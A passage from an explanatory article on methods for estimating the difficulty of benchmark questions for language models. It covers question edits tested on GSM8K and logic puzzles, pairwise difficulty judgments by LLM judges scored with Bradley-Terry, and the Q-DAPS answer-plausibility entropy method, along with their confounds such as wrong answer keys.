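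In one GSM8K question, four dogs need different amounts of exercise, and the solver has to find the last dog's distance from the average. An edit made the question easier by reducing the number of dogs to three. In another question, someone buys three kinds of clothing, and the edit added a fourth. Two language models then solved each edited question from scratch and checked that it had an answer and that the intended property had changed. The researchers discarded any edit that either model rejected.

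Measuring the new difficulties on the Rasch scale would have required running thousands of models again. Instead, the researchers ran 17 models on the GSM8K edits and 16 on the logic puzzles, and compared accuracy:

| Dataset and aim of the edit | Edits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | Edits that worked as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.8% | −15.3 | 70.9% |
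| GSM8K, easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% | +32.2 | 92.2% |
| Logic puzzles, harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% | −23.9 | 77.6% |
| Logic puzzles, easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% | +28.5 | 85.5% |

The effects are large and appear in nearly all the models. On GSM8K, 14 of the 17 models did worse after the harder edits and 16 did better after the easier ones. The three models that didn't fit the pattern for harder edits, two on GSM8K and one on the logic puzzles, had less than 15% accuracy to begin with and so had little room to fall. (A third GSM8K model stayed at 1.4%.)

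The "before" scores come from old records, but the researchers ran the edited questions themselves, so a difference in prompts or grading could have raised or lowered all the new scores. It couldn't have lowered accuracy on one set of edits and raised it on the other, which makes the two results together much better evidence than either alone.

The sizes of these effects are less certain. If the edited property alone explained the change, questions made easier should end up about as easy as questions that never had the property. On GSM8K they ended up easier, at 57.8% compared with 45.0%. The two sets contain different questions, so they needn't match exactly, but answer checking may also have contributed. Two strong models had confirmed the answer to every edited question, while some of the originals probably had wrong answer keys. Part of the 32-point gain may therefore come from repairing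 defective questions. Memorization could instead lower scores on the harder edits, because a model that saw the original during training can't recall the answer to the new version. Edits that change only the names and numbers would show how large these side effects are.

Editing a question is also not enough to distinguish difficulty from defects. Replacing a correct answer key with a wrong one would make nearly every model fail, even though the question they see would be the same. Someone has to check that the edited question is sound.

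The results also depend on which models are tested. The researchers looked for explanations of why earlier models failed, then tested the edits on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, many of them from 2024 or before. Even among these, the harder edits to the logic puzzles had very different effects. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat's accuracy fell from 88% to 37%, while Phi-3-medium's fell only from 81% to 69%. A current leading model might solve both versions every time, in which case the fourth item of clothing would make no difference to its accuracy.

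### Asking a model which question is harder

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, propose a method called LLM compare, which uses neither failures nor an answer key. A language model reads two questions and picks the more difficult one, with the instruction not to solve them. The researchers turn many such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula:

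$$P(\text{judge picks } i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a question's difficulty score. This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the model, so a gap of one unit means that the judge picks the harder question 73% of the time. The gap can't be used to infer how often anyone solves either question.

The judges were OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 1,876 algebra problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, form over 1.7 million pairs. The researchers used only about 34,000 comparisons, after tests with a smaller model showed that 36 per problem gave nearly the same scores as 200.

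| Compared with | Questions | Correlation, o3 | Correlation, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty labels, Omni-MATH | 1,876 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Students' results, Cambridge English reading | 787 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Students' results, an Indian entrance exam in mathematics | 34 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| The model's own failures, Omni-MATH | 1,876 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The agreement with the labels is impressive, but it overstates how well the method works. Some labels came from experts' ratings of competitions, and GPT-4o assigned the rest using those ratings as a guide, so the comparison is partly between the judgments of two language models. The correlations with students' actual results are considerably lower.

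These judges never see the answer key, so an error in it can't make a question look harder to them. The method can also rank questions that every model fails, or that nobody has solved yet, which neither EIP nor the Rasch model can do. In these respects, it avoids the circularity of estimating difficulty together with model competency.

The judge might rate questions as hard because it can't solve them itself, which would bring its own failures back in. The correlation of 0.24 in the last row of the table is fairly reassuring about this. A correlation with a record of right and wrong answers can't reach 1, and with o3's accuracy of 83.5% the maximum would be about 0.67 if the scores follow a bell curve, but 0.24 is weak even against that maximum. It also means that the scores are a poor guide to which questions the model will fail.

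Ballon and colleagues also reversed 10% of the judge's choices at random, which reduced the correlation with the original scores by less than 6%. Occasional random errors therefore don't matter much, since each score averages many choices. More comparisons wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as rating long questions as hard, because it would affect all the choices in the same way. The scores depend on the judge instead of the model pool, and finding such a bias requires outside evidence, such as how many people solve the questions.

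### How convincing are the wrong answers?

A question may be hard because it has many tempting wrong answers. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, turn this idea into a method called Q-DAPS. A language model reads a question with its correct answer, lists up to 20 wrong answers, and rates how plausible each one is from 0 to 100. The method lowers the ratings of famous people and places, using the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages, and divides each rating by the total to get shares $p_i$. With $N$ wrong answers, the difficulty is

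$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 N}$$

The difficulty is the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Four equally plausible wrong answers give a difficulty of 1. If one of the four has 85% of the total and the others have 5% each, the difficulty is 0.42.

Because the formula uses only shares, four absurd answers rated 1 out of 100 give the same difficulty as four convincing ones rated 90. Even so, the scores were related to failure. The researchers used them to split 2,000 questions from each of four datasets into an easier and a harder half, and ten models did better on the easier half in every dataset. The gap in average accuracy was between 0.75 and 1.09 times the spread in accuracy among the models, larger than with any other method they tried. When the judge didn't see the correct answer, the gap shrank to between 0.51 and 0.83 times that spread.

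The method does use model failures to choose two settings, the number of wrong answers and the strength of the Wikipedia adjustment. The researchers tried many combinations and apparently kept the one that best separated the ten models' results on each dataset. Two settings can't encode much about individual questions, but tuning them this way makes the reported gaps larger than they would be on new data. Three of the ten models were Llama models, like the judge, so their judgments of plausibility may resemble the judge's.

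A wrong answer key can push a question's plausibility-based difficulty score and its failure rate in opposite directions. One question asks for the original nationality of the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. The answer key has "Turkish", apparently because of where he was born, and all ten models answered "Greek". By failure rate, the question has the maximum difficulty. But Q-DAPS rated it as easy, because "Greek" was far more plausible than any other answer on the judge's list of supposedly wrong ones. If every model fails a question that Q-DAPS rates as easy, the evaluator has a good reason to check the key, although a misconception shared by the judge and the models would produce the same disagreement.
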